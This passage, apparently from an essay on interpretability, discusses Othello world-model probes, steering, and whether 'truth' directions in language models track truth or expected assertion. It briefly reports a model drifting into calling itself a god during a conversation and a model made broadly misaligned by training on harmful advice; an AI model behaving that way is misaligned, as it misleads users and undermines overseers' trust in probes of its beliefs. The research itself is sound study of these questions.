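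*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* finds that the arrangement of month-related features in activation space matches how often those features are active together, which suggests that the arrangement results from superposition. A ring of months might therefore be one feature with 12 values, or 12 features that ended up beside one another because the same texts mention them. If it is one feature, a month's position on the ring could be part of what the pattern means. Investigators can find out by testing whether the model uses the angle, as it seems to when it adds numbers.

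### A board game in the activations

The clearest evidence of use comes from networks that learn the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips any opposing discs that it encloses in a line between two of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million transcripts of random legal games. The network received each move as one of 60 arbitrary tokens, with no rules or picture of the board. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. It did nearly as well when the training set left out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, so it hadn't just memorised games.

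*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) retells an analogy for what the researchers found next. Someone playing Othello notices that a crow outside calls out legal moves, then discovers that the crow has laid out two sorts of seeds in a grid that matches the board. The match shows that the seeds covary with the board, but to show that the crow uses them, one would have to move a seed and see whether the call changes.

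Li and colleagues trained probes with a hidden layer to read the state of each tile on the board from the network's activations. The error rate was as low as 1.7%, compared with at least 25% for a network with random weights. The researchers then altered the activations until the probe's output changed for one tile, and compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. In 1,000 such cases, the average number of wrong predictions was 2.68 without the alteration and 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 cases, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06 even though no legal game could reach the altered board, so the network can't have been retrieving a memorized game.

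Probes that used only a weighted sum did badly, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in a complicated form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the probes had been trained to read out the wrong property. Weighted sums reached only 75% accuracy on whether a tile was black, white or empty, but up to 99.6% on whether it was "mine", "yours" or empty from the point of view of the player about to move. A black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's, so a readout of its colour has to combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is. No weighted sum can do that, for the same reason that none can separate the frog's fly and shadow from its beetle and twig. Adding the "mine" direction for a tile to the activations was enough to change the tile's owner, and left an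 average of 0.10 errors.

The network has other routes to a legal move besides its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, when most empty tiles are legal, the legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board does. Editing the board still changed the predictions at that stage. The vehicle is also spread over several layers. Most of these experiments edit many layers at once, although *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) notes that editing a single layer also has some effect. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), a linear representation of the board appears even in a network with one layer. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven kinds of language model on the game and matched their features to the board without supervision,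 with up to 99% accuracy.

### Changing the rules to narrow down the content

It is unclear whether the "mine" direction means that a tile holds my disc or that I was the last player to place or flip a disc there. In ordinary Othello, apart from the four starting discs, one is true exactly when the other is, so an intervention that changes one changes the other. Both descriptions also fit the network's inputs equally well, because the transcripts came from a program and there were never any physical discs. The same problem arises in deciding whether the frog's signal means food or small dark things.

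Researchers can, however, change the environment a network learns from. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) invented variants of Othello and trained single networks on pairs of games. In one variant, enclosed discs are removed instead of flipped, so the last player to change a tile may have left it empty. Yet probe directions found with ordinary Othello worked nearly as well for editing the network's representation of the board in this variant as directions found with the variant itself. If the shared direction meant "I last changed this tile", we would expect it to fail for removed discs. The result therefore favours "this tile holds my disc", at least for a network that has learned both games. A network that has learned only ordinary Othello may contain nothing that determines which of the two the direction means.

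The directions for the two games were only moderately alike (average cosine about 0.67), so their geometry was a poor guide to whether the network could use one in place of the other. In another variant, the rules stayed the same but each tile had a different token. The raw similarity was 0.03, no better than chance, but it rose to 0.98 after the best possible rotation. Random sets of directions also reach 0.68 after rotation, so 0.98 is less impressive than it seems, but it is still well above chance.

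Chawla and colleagues also studied move sequences that are legal under two sets of rules but leave different boards, so no single board pattern can be correct for both games. They found a place in the middle layers that registers which game is being played. Steering it changed which rules the network applied, while a matched control did not. A trainer who generated the transcript under one set of rules could say that the network represented the wrong board. But the moves so far would not show this, so the standard for the mistake depends on how the transcript was generated, not on anything the network has seen.

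### Steering language models

In large language models, the same kind of intervention is called steering. The experimenter adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs and observes how its output changes. If adding a "Paris" direction makes the model write about Paris, a natural conclusion is that the direction means Paris.

The two-unit frog shows why this can be too quick. The frog responds only to the sum of the two activations, but a cut-off of 0.8 on unit 1 picks out the fly, so a researcher might take unit 1 to be a fly detector. To test this, the researcher adds 0.4 to unit 1 when a twig is there. The sum rises from 0.8 to 1.2 and the frog snaps, which seems to confirm the label. But adding 0.4 to unit 2 would have had the same effect. Moving the activations far enough along any direction that isn't at right angles to the one the system uses will change the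 behaviour. This may be why the partly random autoencoders of Korznikov and colleagues were as good for editing behaviour as the ordinary ones.

The Othello experiments are more convincing because they test much more detailed predictions. When a tile is changed, the rules determine which moves are legal, and the network's predictions match nearly all of them. Most concepts in a language model have no such exact consequences, so experimenters need other controls, such as pushing the activations equally far in other directions.

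*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that steering along the same direction could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. Either the direction's content changes, or the rest of the model starts to use it differently. On a theory that bases content on use, these may be the same change.

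### What does a "truth" direction track?

Error is easiest to study where a model seems to have a state for truth. A probe trained on true and false statements can find a direction that separates new true statements from false ones quite well. But people also tend to assert true statements, and a model trained to be helpful tends to say them, so the direction might track truth, what people commonly assert, or what the model would say.

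What probes for truth detect in a model's activations may not simply be truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the encoded "truth" as consistency with the majority of examples in the training data. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) compares linear and non-linear probes with asking the model directly whether a statement is correct, and concludes that representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that a probe with only two answers has no category for statements that a model has no grounds to accept or reject. After adding a "neither" category, it concludes that common linear classifiers don't capture reliable directions for truth.

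Separating these possibilities requires cases in which they predict different results. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a "factuality" direction for Gemma 3 27B on yes-or-no questions with each answer filled in. They then told the model that it was opposite day and gave it a few examples of reversed answers. Its accuracy on general questions dropped from 99% to 12%, as it should in such a game, and the direction flipped, so that false answers scored as more factual. Since neither the facts nor what people commonly assert had changed, the direction had been tracking something like the right answer to give.

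The researchers then fitted a new direction that had to classify answers correctly both in ordinary conditions and on opposite day, which should have brought it closer to truth. But when they replayed a conversation in which the model supposedly talked about the spiritual power of chakras and finally called itself a god, the new direction's scores also flipped for questions about chakras, while its scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same. The model's answers changed along with the scores. Its accuracy fell from 78% to 0% on the chakra questions, but it still got 95% of the general questions right. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed. A science-fiction story, clearly presented as a story, had much less effect.

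Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, reached a more reassuring result about role-play. They had Llama 3.3 70B take on 15 historical personas, such as Darwin, and tested false claims that the persona would have accepted, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They compared these with other false claims on the same topics, which the persona would have rejected. They scaled each probe so that its output averaged 0 on false statements and 1 on true ones. They also tested whether the model would stand by a false claim when challenged, and whether it would reason from that claim to answer another question.

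| Training | Rise in truth score | Stands by the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of the persona's answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper training in the persona's character | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful advice, which made the model broadly misaligned | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row uses different claims from the other rows. Its truth score covers statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people behind them, while its other two figures cover a wider set of falsehoods. The first row shows that a model can learn to talk like Darwin while the truth score for Darwin's errors hardly changes, so the truth direction tracked more than what the model would say. A separate direction for what the persona would accept was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction.

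The scores give less support to the idea that the direction tracks truth. Darwin-style falsehoods averaged 0.43 after the persona training, which had raised their score by only 0.05. They must have started at about 0.38, well above ordinary false statements. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may respond to coherence or likelihood. If so, false claims that educated people once made in print would score highly.

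The scores flipped in one study and barely moved in the other, but the studies used different models and different probes. Sturgeon and colleagues mostly scored a bare statement after an instruction or some training, while Lampinen and colleagues scored answers at the end of a conversation in which the model appeared to have already taken a position. Such a conversation gives the model much stronger evidence about what comes next in it. A direction that tracks what would be asserted next in a text of that kind could explain both results, although neither study tested this directly.

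A third experiment, in *Social Priors* (2026), took a single truth direction from the open model Qwen3-32B and applied it unchanged to 15 fine-tuned models, each of which had learned to accept one description of the world and reject three others. In a typical model, the direction still scored an ordinary true statement higher than a false one 96% of the time. The experimenters also negated claims from the descriptions, which should have made little difference if the direction only registered familiar topics. In all 12 cases they could test, negation lowered the scores of claims from the description a model had learned to accept and raised the scores of claims from the rejected ones. So the direction responds to what is being claimed, but its scores follow whichever description the model has learned to accept.

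The direction could still mean "true" despite these results. People's beliefs also follow what they have learned to accept, and they are still mistaken when they are false. The direction's scores on chakras at the end of that conversation were wrong if it means "true" and right if it means "fits what is being said here", so the scores alone don't show which it means.

Intervention experiments haven't yet settled which of these readings is right. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* cites evidence that pushing activations along a truth direction makes models more likely to produce truthful completions, although their outputs sometimes disagree with what the direction encodes. A direction with either content would have this effect, because in ordinary conversations the true answer is usually also the one that fits.

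A model's training history might help determine what the state represents. Training to predict text corrects a model when it fails to match what a writer said next, whether or not the writer was right. Further training that rewards factual answers corrects it for saying false things. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this further training is why a direction for the expected answer lines up with the facts. On a theory that bases content on function, the state would have been wrong about chakras only if the further training had shaped how the model uses it. An experimenter could investigate this by comparing the direction, and its effects on the model's answers, before and after that training.
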